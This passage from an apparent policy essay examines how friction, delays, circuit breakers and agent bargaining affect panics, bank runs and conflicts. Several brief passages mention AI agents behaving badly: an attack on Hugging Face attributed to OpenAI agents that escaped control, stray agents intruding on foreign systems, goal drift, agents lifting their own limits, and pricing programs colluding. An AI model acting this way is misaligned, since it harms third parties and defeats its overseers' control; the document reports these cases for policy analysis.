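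Budish and his co-authors would replace this race with frequent auctions, perhaps ten a second. The exchange would collect the orders from each interval and match them at a single price. The dealer would usually have time to cancel, and the ten traders would have to outbid one another, driving the price towards 101. A trader who was faster by a ten-thousandth of a second would gain from that speed only if the news came in the last thousandth of the interval.

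The economists studied brief gaps between the prices of the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index to show what the race was worth. A typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, so traders had to be faster to profit from it, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

Auctions could steady a market by protecting dealers from these races, which might encourage dealers to offer larger quantities. They would also bring together buyers and sellers who would otherwise miss each other, as the reopening auction after the five-second pause of 2010 may have done. But ten auctions a second would still allow 36,000 rounds of reaction an hour. An auction every ten minutes would limit everyone to six rounds an hour, the pace of the human traders in the earlier model, though traders in a hurry would look for another market between auctions. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which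 had matched orders every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

### Limits on withdrawals

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank can prevent a run by announcing in advance that it will stop paying out after a certain number of withdrawals. American money market funds tried something similar after the 2008 crisis, and the change may have made the next run worse.

The new rules took effect in 2016 and applied mainly to prime funds, which lend to companies and banks. If a fund could turn less than 30% of its assets into cash within a week, its board could charge investors up to 2% to withdraw, or impose a gate, which blocked withdrawals for up to ten business days. Morgan Lewis' *SEC adopts further money market fund reforms* (2023) explains that gates were meant to create a cooling-off period during market turmoil.

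A simple example shows the flaw. A company keeps $1 million in a fund and has an even chance of needing it for wages in the next two weeks. If a gate blocks the money when the company needs it, borrowing at short notice will cost $10,000. Moving the money to a fund that holds only government debt costs $100 in lost interest. The company should leave as soon as it thinks the chance of a gate is above 2%, even if it is certain that the fund will eventually repay everyone. In Diamond and Dybvig's example, by contrast, the people who wait don't need their money before the end.

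In March 2020, investors withdrew heavily from prime funds. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that the funds' liquidity restrictions had made the run worse by giving investors a reason to leave before others did. In a shorter account quoted by Crane Data, the economists based this conclusion on a comparison with the runs of 2008 and 2011, before the restrictions existed.

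*Preemptive Runs and the Offshore U.S. Dollar Money Market Funds Industry* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares American prime funds for large investors with two types of offshore dollar fund. The American funds and one offshore type had gates and fees, while the other offshore type had neither. The share prices of the American funds and the offshore funds without gates both moved with the value of their assets, so if investors had worried only about losses on those assets, withdrawals from the two should have been similar. Instead, withdrawals from the American funds resembled those from the offshore funds with gates, which the economists took as evidence that investors had left to avoid being locked in.

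The limits on withdrawals probably enlarged the March 2020 run on prime money market funds, but the run would probably have happened without them. In September 2008, before funds had gates, investors withdrew about $300 billion from prime funds in a week after one fund lost money on loans to the bank Lehman Brothers. In March 2020 companies wanted cash for many reasons and were selling even government bonds to get it. Small investors also withdrew a great deal, but no more from funds whose liquid assets were near the 30% level, below which gates were allowed, than from others. No fund imposed a gate, so the evidence concerns only investors' fear that one would.

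Most small investors probably did not know how close their fund was to the limit, and their inattention kept them from withdrawing early. An agent could check the figure every day for every customer, so a rule that worked on inattentive savers might fail once they had agents.

Fund managers also acted early. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), the threshold probably encouraged them to sell hard-to-sell assets at poor prices to keep their share of ready cash above 30%. According to a paper by Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, a fund that closes its gate may help its own investors but frighten those in other funds. The Cato Institute's *Recent trouble among money market mutual funds* argues that the Federal Reserve made emergency loans because it feared this reaction.

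In July 2023 the SEC removed gates and the link between withdrawal fees and the 30% level. Some funds must now charge departing investors for the cost of raising cash on days of heavy withdrawals. If the fund estimates that cost correctly, investors who leave early no longer pass it on to those who stay. Investors still have some reason to leave before the charge applies.

### Cancelling trades in nickel

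An exchange can also use human judgement after the event, as the London Metal Exchange (LME) did in March 2022. Nickel prices had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. Firms that had bet on lower prices, including the Chinese producer Tsingshan, had to provide more cash as security or buy contracts to close their bets, and that buying pushed the price up further.

According to the High Court judgment in *Elliott Associates v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023), the nickel price rose by 69% on Monday 7 March, nearly five times the next largest daily move in twenty years. A committee of the exchange met at 4 p.m. and let trading continue because it concluded that traders reasonably feared sanctions on Russian supplies. During the night the price doubled from just under $50,000 a tonne to $101,365.

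The LME had price bands, but only junior staff were on duty from 1 a.m. to 7 a.m., and they suspended the bands at about 4:49 without alerting senior managers. According to the FCA, which regulates British exchanges, these staff had learned to look for mistaken orders and faulty trading programs and did not recognise other kinds of disorder. Matthew Chamberlain, the chief executive, woke at about 5:30. By 5:50 he had decided the market was disorderly, because he knew of no news that could explain the price rise. The exchange stopped trading at 8:15 and just after midday cancelled all the nickel trades made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. Chamberlain had estimated that firms would have to find more than $10 billion in additional security, and two had already said on Monday that they were out of cash.

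In 2025 the FCA fined the London Metal Exchange (LME) £9.2 million and said the exchange's failures had let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. But the LME pointed out that the FCA had not found that working bands could have prevented the disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025).

The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street challenged the cancellation in court. Elliott said it had lost $456 million in profits, and Jane Street claimed about $15 million. The High Court ruled in November 2023 that the LME could cancel trades in exceptional circumstances and did not have to consult traders first. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that Elliott's rights under its trades had always been subject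 to the exchange's power to cancel them.

*London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) reports Elliott's objection that traders on other exchanges could no longer be certain that a trade would stand. This worry is practical as well as legal, because desperate nickel buyers needed sellers that night, and a seller who expects the exchange to cancel profitable trades may stay away next time. Fear of cancellation was also among the worries of American share dealers in May 2010.

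The courts decided whether the LME had acted lawfully, not whether it had acted wisely. The exchange made a distinction that a simple rule would have missed. It let Monday's trades stand because it thought the news explained them, and cancelled Tuesday's because nothing seemed to explain them. The LME later limited daily price changes to 15%. Under that limit, trading on the Monday would have stopped at about $33,000, and the price would have taken four days to reach Monday's actual close. Senior managers would have had far more time, but traders would have had to wait days for a price that the exchange considered reasonable.

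### Human approval and Breeden's speech

The LME's bands included a form of human approval. The exchange rejected an order outside the band unless the traders confirmed that it was intentional. This check catches typing mistakes, but it doesn't stop a firm that is forced to buy nickel at any price, because the firm will confirm the order.

Requiring owners to approve an agent's actions has the same weakness. A depositor asked whether her agent may move her savings out of a troubled bank will probably say yes, since leaving is her best response. Approval is therefore good at catching an agent that misunderstands its owner but much less useful against a coordination failure. It may still delay withdrawals, as would Barr's proposal to require consent for each action.

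Human approval also takes more time than reviewers have. If an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, checking one day's decisions takes 33 hours. The GMAC employee who signed 10,000 foreclosure documents a month had about a minute for each one. Reviewing only the largest 1% of decisions would take 20 minutes, but a bank run can consist of thousands of small transfers that would never reach the reviewer.

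Such numbers support the doubts Breeden raised in a June 2026 speech about having a person approve every action. She also said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind. She worried that agents responding alike to the same triggers could widen price swings in a crisis, especially if their goals had drifted from those their owners gave them.

The market-wide switches she mentioned would work like circuit breakers, but would be used in response to a meltdown caused by faulty AI models. She did not propose a rule, but suggested that the Bank's simulations with other central banks could examine whether such switches are needed. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* reports that a committee of British MPs criticised the Bank and the FCA in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

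In Breeden's example, a faulty model causes a failure of control. In the argument about friction, nothing is faulty, so whoever held the switch would have to decide that thousands of reasonable sales amounted to a meltdown. A price limit could remove the need for that judgment, but it would bring back the magnet effect. If the switch stopped only AI agents, and those agents did much of the buying as well as the selling, the remaining human traders might find few buyers, as sellers did in 2010 when the dealers withdrew.

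### Emergency channels between states

An emergency channel lets one government tell another what is happening before it reacts. This helps leaders who have a few hours to use that time well, although it does not slow anyone's weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could take half a day to arrive. The two governments opened a direct line in 1963 and first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war.

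On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

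In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says a likely reason to send a warning through the channel is that an agent has broken into computer systems in the other country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on when an incident was serious enough to pass on. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how either side could assure the other that an intrusion by stray agents was not a deliberate attack.

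Much was still undecided on 17 November 2026, the day before Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were due to attend a summit in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A week earlier, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had described plans for a direct way to report serious incidents but did not say whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

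OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the US government could not have told the Chinese government during the attack that an American laboratory had lost control of its agents, because it would not have known. Faster detection by the companies may matter more than faster communication between the two governments.

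Crisis calls also work only if both governments answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. The two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made little progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export restrictions lifted.

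Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. Their model is the talks between the US and Chinese armed forces about safety at sea. China suspended these in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. Even a well-designed channel may therefore close when relations are at their worst.

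### Keeping a delay that rivals drop

A delay immediately hurts whoever adopts it, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a broker makes every client wait ten minutes before selling, and in a panic prices fall by 1% a minute. Its clients get prices nearly 10% lower than clients of a broker with no delay do. They bear that whole loss, and if the broker is small, its delay hardly slows the fall. Clients who understand this will leave, even if they would prefer every broker to have the same delay.

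NYSE American, a small exchange, copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. IEX kept its own delay and remained in business with a few percent of American share trading. IEX can offer its delay as an advantage because it protects the customers who choose it, but an exchange can't attract customers that way with a delay that mainly protects outsiders.

States face a similar choice, with no regulator above them. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that weeks before the September agreement, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down so that the United States would keep its lead over China. A channel for discussing AI incidents may have been easier to agree on because it does not require either country to slow down.

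The delays that stay in force usually apply to everyone in a market at once. Market-wide halts in the United States apply to all of the country's stock exchanges. Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common halt, and if one had stopped trading on its own in October 2025, its customers would have been unable to close positions while prices fell elsewhere. A limit also works only if the agents it restrains cannot lift it themselves.

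### Fixed rules and human judgement

Human friction is hard to plan around. Traders in 1987 could not know which dealers would fail to answer the telephone. Predictable rules are fairer and easier to prepare for, and everyone can check whether the exchange has followed them. In Shanghai in 2016, for example, traders knew in advance what would happen if the market moved 5% or 7%. European law, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires exchanges to have "non-discretionary" rules for fair and orderly trading. It also requires them to be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases, and someone has to judge which cases are exceptional.

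Designers can make a rule less predictable by adding chance. The London Stock Exchange ends its closing auction at a random moment within a short period, so nobody can be sure of placing the last order. A regulator could choose the level that triggers a halt at random each day within a published range. Investors would then have no exact limit to trade ahead of, although they would still have reason to hurry as prices approached the range. A company might object that its shares had stopped trading on a day when a different draw would have let them continue.

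A delay set by rule does not depend on the details of the particular case, even if the rule includes an element of chance. Petrov doubted the warning of September 1983 partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. A rule that delayed every launch by ten minutes would have given him longer to think, but it would also have applied in a real attack, when the delay might have left his country unable to respond.

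## What bargaining would have to achieve to replace friction

Unlike a fixed delay, an agreement can fit the case at hand. If one of the two passengers in self-driving cars paid the other 2 to take the beach road, each would end up with 4 instead of 3, and neither agent would have to slow down or disobey. If software agents could strike such bargains easily, people might no longer need the protection that human friction provides by accident.

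### The hopeful case

Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, examined cases where one party's activity harms another. Suppose a factory's smoke does 60 of damage to a neighbour and a filter costs 40. If the law favours the neighbour, the factory fits the filter to avoid paying 60. If the law favours the factory, the neighbour can pay it 50 to fit the filter, and each gains 10. The factory fits the filter in both cases, and the law determines only who pays for it. Medema (2020) gives a careful version of the Coase theorem, in which rational parties who can bargain at no cost will use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at the start.

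Bargaining usually takes effort. If the smoke did 0.1 of damage to each of 600 households, somebody would have to visit them all, agree on shares and collect the money, for a total gain of 20. The effort that kept diners from booking thirty tables also keeps these households from buying a filter together, so agents that remove that effort could do good as well as harm.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them all day. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel lorries entering the street, and a delivery company's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to clear the way. Obadia (2026),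 writing for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is already collapsing the costs of finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements.

Agents could also bargain for longer than people can. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that people settle partly because their time is scarce, while an agent can run many negotiations at once and could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. They expect agents to make some market designs practical for the first time. But they leave the overall effect on welfare open, because each person may gain from using an agent, yet all may be worse off once everyone has one.

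Quick bargaining would matter most in a panic, when agents might be able to negotiate a rescue as fast as they withdrew deposits.

### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

In September 1998, human bargainers had to arrange a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management before a panic began. The American hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment partnership for wealthy clients) had borrowed heavily to bet that unusual gaps between interest rates would close. In August, Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt, and the gaps widened around the world. By the end of that month, the fund had lost 52% of its value since the start of the year.

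More than 75 firms had contracts with Long-Term Capital Management. William McDonough (1998), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress he had feared that if the fund defaulted, these firms would all rush to close hundreds of billions of dollars of transactions. The sharp price moves would frighten other investors into selling, which would move prices further. Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from seizing a firm's assets, but Haubrich (2007), in *Some Lessons on the Rescue of Long-Term Capital Management*, explains that many derivatives contracts were exempt, so their holders could take the collateral and sell it. This exemption gave them a reason to act early, like depositors in a bank run.

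The rescue took three weeks from the first public sign of trouble:

- On 2 September the fund's partners wrote to their investors about the losses and asked for new money. The market knew within days.
- On 20 September officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the fund and found that its positions were much larger than traders imagined.
- On 22 September Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan met at the New York Fed's invitation. With the Swiss bank UBS, they looked into taking over the fund's positions, found this unworkable, and drafted a plan for a joint investment.
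- On 23 September a rival group of investors made an offer, and McDonough suspended the talks until it lapsed at 12:30 p.m. After five more hours of discussion, fourteen firms agreed to invest and two declined.

The fourteen firms put in $3.6 billion and took control of the fund, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. The Federal Reserve lent nothing. Its chairman said the New York Fed had sought only to make an orderly private solution more likely (Greenspan, 1998, *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*).

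The danger the Fed was trying to avert may not have been very large. Greenspan put the chance of a systemic collapse significantly below 50%. The economist Kevin Dowd argued that the fund would have survived anyway, and that the Fed's involvement got the fund's partners a better deal than the rival bid from Warren Buffett's group. That bid would have left them with nothing, while the consortium let them keep 10%. Haubrich also reviews later studies suggesting that investors never seriously doubted the solvency of the banks involved.

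The rival offer shows how haste can undermine a bargain. According to the journalist Roger Lowenstein, its drafters wrote it as a bid for the management company, which did not include the fund's portfolio. The partners had about two and a half hours to reply, and nobody corrected the mistake in time.

Myron Scholes, a partner in the fund, wrote that some firms were already withholding collateral they owed it, while others claimed to be first in line for payment. He credited the Fed with acting quickly enough to prevent bankruptcy. An automated creditor instructed to protect its owner might have closed its positions on 2 September, but automated negotiators might also have agreed on the joint investment that evening. Faster negotiation would still leave three problems: the parties hide information, they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement, and there may be too many of them to reach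 one.

### Private information

The seller of a boat knows the lowest price she would accept, and the buyer knows the highest price he would pay. Each has reason to mislead the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if the ranges of possible values overlap, both sides are free to walk away, and no outsider subsidises them, no bargaining rules can bring about every worthwhile sale.

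Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best possible rules, the boat changes hands only if the buyer values it at least 1/4 more than the seller does. One simple way to achieve this is for both sides to write down a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. The seller does best by asking for two-thirds of her value plus 1/4, and the buyer by offering two-thirds of his value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.3 therefore asks for 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they miss a deal worth 0.2.

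These bargainers miss 44% of the worthwhile sales, but the missed sales are the least valuable. The possible gain averages 1/6 per meeting, and the best rules capture 9/64, or about 84% of it. Losses can be larger with other distributions of values. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that they need not exceed half of the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

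Faster bargaining does not raise the 27/32 limit. The proof covers any bargaining rules, even those allowing a million offers a second, because a mediator could reproduce the result. The mediator would ask each side for its value, work out how the two would have haggled, and announce the outcome. If a seller gained by misreporting her value to the mediator, she would also have gained by haggling as if she had that other value. Any limit on what a mediator can achieve when both sides report honestly therefore applies to every form of haggling.

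Making bargaining easier may even remove a source of information. A union that strikes for two months shows that it cares about its demand, but when an agent loses almost nothing by waiting, its patience doesn't show how much the demand matters. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same loss in job applications, from which employers learn less once software can write them by the thousand. They expect some platforms to reintroduce friction deliberately.

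Verified disclosure might achieve what faster bargaining cannot. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, the theorem implicitly assumes that neither side can prove its value. If buyers could, one who valued the boat at 0.5 would do so to avoid a price of 0.6. The seller would then suspect that anyone who stayed silent had a higher value, so buyers at 0.6 would prove theirs too, and so on up the scale.

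Software agents make such proof look feasible, because an owner's limit may be written in the agent's instructions. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that could share preferences without exposing the private data behind them. But an owner who expects the agent to prove its instructions can write 0.4 in them instead of 0.5. Disclosure works better for things an outsider can check, such as a bank's bonds or a hedge fund's positions, than for private preferences, such as how much somebody wants a boat.

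The theorem is also less severe in other settings. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many studies in which trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) finds that the obstacle can ease when the parties trade several assets that can substitute for one another. The Ohio State notes give a remedy for two people who each own half of the boat. Both report a value, and whoever reports the higher one buys the other's half for a third of that value. Since neither knows whether they will be buying or selling, the seller's temptation to exaggerate cancels the buyer's temptation to understate.

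Panics and wars are so destructive that the parties usually have much to gain from an agreement, while the deals missed under the theorem mostly offer small gains. Private information is more dangerous when the parties disagree about what would happen without a deal.

### Wars that both sides would rather avoid

The political scientist James Fearon set out this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. A expects 50 from fighting (60 minus 10), and B expects 30 (40 minus 10). Both sides therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. The range is 20 wide because war would cost the two sides 20 in total.

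If the two disagree about who would win, the bargaining range can vanish. Suppose A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks A has a 50% chance. A then demands at least 70, and B will concede no more than 60. Disclosing their forces honestly would close the gap, but a state that reveals a secret weapon helps its enemy counter it, and a weak state has reason to bluff. A trusted system that inspected both sides and reported only the odds could help, if each government let it see everything.

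Shifting power can cause a war even if both governments know all the facts. Suppose A is growing stronger and next year will have a 90% chance of winning. It will then expect 80 from a war and accept nothing less, which leaves B at most 20. B can expect 30 by fighting today, so it has reason to attack. Both would do better than in a war today if A promised never to take more than 60 and kept its word, because A would get 60 instead of 50 and B would get 40 instead of 30. But B knows that A will gain by breaking the promise next year.

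This leaves out what B receives in the meantime. If power shifts slowly, A can keep the peace by giving B a larger share now, so the danger is greatest when the shift is large and sudden. Agents could settle the terms of A's promise in a second, but that would not make A keep it. Krier accepts a version of this objection from the economist Daron Acemoglu, that rulers cannot credibly promise not to abuse their power because nobody above them enforces the promise. He hopes agents will make such abuse more visible, so that rulers have more to lose from it.

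A deposit with a neutral party could also hold A to its word. Next year A could demand 80 to 100 instead of the 60 it promised, so the deposit would have to be more than 40. The neutral party would have to be strong enough to refuse when A asked for the deposit back.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software may allow a kind of promise that people cannot make. Hadfield and Koh describe work from 2004 by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which each player delegates its decision to a program that can read the other player's program before acting. He showed that such programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

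In the two-car example from Sourbut and colleagues, suppose each passenger submits a program that checks whether the other car's program is identical to its own. If so, it follows a public coin toss to decide which car takes the motorway. Otherwise, it takes the motorway. Two copies of this program share the motorway fairly, and each passenger averages a payoff of 4. A passenger who submits any other program faces a rival that takes the motorway, and gets at most 3. Neither passenger gains by switching, and they need no court, payment or shared history. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

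The rule is fragile, since one extra space in the text makes two programs different. Later researchers have studied programs that predict the other program's behavior instead of comparing its text. Current AI agents are hard to predict because, as Hadfield and Koh note, they consist of hundreds of billions of numbers whose workings are still largely mysterious. A government could publish all of those numbers without showing how the agent would behave in a crisis.

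Each side also needs proof that the program it reads is the one the other side will run. To solve the problem of shifting power, A would have to make its program impossible to replace, because next year A will want a different one. This would make A's promise credible, but A's government could no longer correct the program if it turned out to be wrong.

### When everyone must agree

Adding traders to a market makes agreement easier because a buyer who fails with one seller can try another, but adding people whose consent is essential makes it harder. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that when every member of a large group has private information and can veto a project, the chance of a voluntary agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the project is worth more than it costs.

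Krier recognises that if a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street, one of them can hold out for a fortune. He proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software combines these into one offer that pays everyone the same. He argues that overstating this price is pointless because it doesn't raise the owner's payment and may prevent the deal. That is true for most members, but if the common price has to satisfy everyone, the owner with the highest minimum sets it and can gain by overstating. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the price they claim, which would make overstating expensive.

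Preventing a bank run takes a less demanding agreement, because a bank can survive if some depositors leave. Suppose 100 depositors have 1 each in a bank that holds 20 in cash and has lent the other 80 to sound borrowers. Each depositor can make a conditional commitment to leave the money in place for three months, which takes effect only if at least 80 people sign. If 80 sign, at most 20 people can withdraw, and the bank has the cash to pay them. Loan repayments will cover the remaining deposits, so nobody has a reason to run.

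Signing is safe because the promise binds only if enough people sign. If only 79 do, it lapses and every signer is free to leave. A depositor who decides to stay calm without signing lacks this protection and may be left with nothing if the others panic.

The promise has to be binding. If signers could still withdraw, a rumour would make each doubt that the others would keep their word, and leaving first would again be the safest choice. A small fine would not stop them, because a depositor who is late in a run may lose everything. The bank would have to refuse withdrawals from the signers' accounts until the three months were over. Restricting the depositor's agent would not be enough, since the depositor could replace the agent or use the bank's own app.

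Depositors also need to sign before a panic. Once ten people have withdrawn, the bank has 10 in cash and 90 depositors, so it still needs 80 signatures but has fewer people to ask. After twenty withdrawals, it needs all 80 remaining depositors to sign. After the twenty-first, it has to start selling loans. Agents could collect the signatures in a second, but they could empty the bank just as fast. A sudden request to sign would itself alarm people. In calm times, most depositors don't know whether they will be the ones who need cash, much as the co-owners of the boat don't know whether they will be buying or selling.

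A conditional commitment stops a run only if the bank is solvent. If the bank's loans are worth only 50, the first 20 people leave with all their money, and the 80 signers share the rest and get about 0.63 each. By signing, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would have locked themselves into a bank whose bond losses nearly equalled its capital. A clause releasing signers when bad news arrives would again give them an incentive to leave early, as gates did for investors in money market funds.

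Each depositor would also prefer to be among the 20 who keep their freedom while others sign. If twenty people expect to need their cash, all of the remaining 80 must sign, so any one of them can block the plan. If the bank held 40 in cash, it would need only 60 signatures. It could also pay signers extra interest, as banks already do on fixed-term deposits. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying signers a bonus if too few people sign, which gives even depositors who expect the plan to fail a reason to sign.

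States already make conditional commitments of this kind. The Paris climate agreement was to take effect once 55 countries producing at least 55% of the world's emissions had joined, which happened in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list, and it has never come into force. Even when a threshold is low enough to be met, members can still leave, as the United States has done twice with the Paris agreement.

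### People outside the deal

McDonough told Congress that he was worried less about the losses of the fund's trading partners than about investors who had never dealt with the fund. Nobody except perhaps the Fed represented those investors when the banks negotiated, but in this case both they and the banks had an interest in an orderly rescue.

Other bargains help the parties at the expense of others. The Cuban missile crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba and Kennedy promised not to invade the island. Kennedy also secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Neither the Cuban nor the Turkish government took part in the decision. The bargain may have prevented a nuclear war, which would have been far worse for both countries, but two powerful states that can reach agreements quickly could use the same ability to divide up a weaker one.

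Sellers who cooperate easily can harm their customers. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence from German petrol stations. Agents that bargain better with one another could make this worse.

Krier answers that outsiders will have agents too. If a factory wants to emit more smoke, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name their price. This could help people who today cannot afford to organise. But it doesn't protect people who have no agent, don't know that a deal will affect them, or are not yet born. Krier also accepts that nobody can bargain with someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen, and leaves that danger to the state.

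### Racing to commit first

A binding promise can also serve as a threat, and whoever commits first gets the best peaceful deal available to it. In Fearon's example, suppose A makes it impossible for itself to accept less than 70. B then gets 30 whether it gives way or fights, so it may as well give way. If B instead binds itself first and refuses to accept less than 50, A gets 50 whether it gives way or fights.

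If both commit before learning what the other has done, their claims add up to 120 and they go to war. A gets 50 and B gets 30, the same as each would have got by giving way. Neither side loses anything by trying to commit first, although war leaves them 20 worse off in total.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in 2019. Each side has reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before it has thought carefully about the consequences. A government usually needs days or weeks to make retreat impossible, for example by moving troops or making public pledges, and its rival can see this and respond. A software agent could commit itself in a fraction of a second.

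Owners can create a milder version of the same conflict when they choose their agents. A negotiator who cares less about reaching an agreement tends to get a better one, and Hadfield and Koh note that an AI agent's preferences can in principle be set much more freely than a human negotiator's. If two firms could make a contract worth 100 and each tells its agent to refuse anything below 60, agents that follow these instructions will end the talks without a deal. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from bargaining.

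Conditional commitments could prevent war if the two sides have similar ideas of a fair division. A could commit to taking 60 provided that B commits to taking 40, which would keep the peace. But each government would choose its own figure. If A's program were set to require 62 and B's to require 42, the programs would start a war that cost 20 over a difference of 4.

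## How AI systems have bargained and mediated so far

Most experiments on AI bargaining have been about shopping, where a failed deal does little harm to either side. An experiment from September 2026 is more relevant to the hopeful case, because its agents could make binding promises during a bank run.

### A bank run with binding promises

Fu and colleagues, whose simulated banks failed in 27 of 35 runs when depositors could only stay or withdraw, repeated the game with three ways of promising to leave money in the bank:

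- The bank offered selected depositors a payment for a promise they could not cancel, and paid them only if it survived.
- The bank asked for unpaid promises, which a depositor could cancel with one round's notice.
- Depositors formed their own coalition. Members could see one another's positions, vote to tell outsiders how much money the coalition had committed, and leave after giving notice.

All three arrangements helped on average. With a depositors' coalition, the bank failed in only 9 of 35 runs, and the withdrawal rate fell from 54% to 18%. Paying for promises was unnecessary, and across this game and the team's two others, paid offers attracted about half as much early participation as the unpaid arrangements. A promised payment also counts as a debt, so a bank that pays depositors to stay moves closer to insolvency.

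The best arrangement depended on the game. When lenders had to decide whether to renew a borrower's loans, an agreement organised by the borrower worked better than a committee of lenders. Some models did no better, or did worse, under an arrangement that helped other models.

Unlike the conditional commitments discussed earlier, these promises took effect immediately, no matter how few others had joined, so the first depositors to sign took a risk. The researchers did not test a conditional version.

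The conditions were also favorable. The simulation software stopped agents from breaking promises and guaranteed that anything they disclosed was true. The bank was sound as long as enough depositors stayed. Copies of the same model filled every role, which may make agreement easier than among agents from rival companies. Part of the benefit may have come from delay, because coalition members who changed their minds had to give notice before withdrawing their money.

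In the simulations in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, depositors could not make promises. Withdrawals followed a similar course when simple rules replaced the language models, which suggests that smarter depositors alone would not have stopped the runs.

### Sharing a fishery

If a bank is sound, some agreement can repay everyone. AI agents have done much worse when a bargain requires somebody to lose. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents shared a simulated lake for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. The fish left after each round's catch doubled, up to the most the lake could hold. A lake with room for 100 could therefore supply 50 a round indefinitely, more than the 35 the five agents needed.

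The agents could always talk to one another. In half the main runs, they could also propose laws, written as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority approved. Rehm tested eight models five times each on three lakes. The table shows how often a group lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving. Members the group had expelled did not count as starving.

| Lake | Talk only | Talk and laws |
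|---|---|---|
| Supplies 50 a round | 52.5% | 75% |
| Shrinks until it supplies 32.5 a round | 5% | 5% |
| Shrinks until it supplies 28 a round | 0% | 2.5% |

Even the improvement on the first lake was no longer statistically significant after Rehm allowed for the number of comparisons.

The third lake can eventually feed four agents but not five. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but across the three lakes, only 1.6% of proposals whose preview named the agent to be expelled won a majority. Rehm then put different versions of one law from a game to a vote. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. This fits the argument for signing up depositors in calm times, before anyone knows who will bear the cost.

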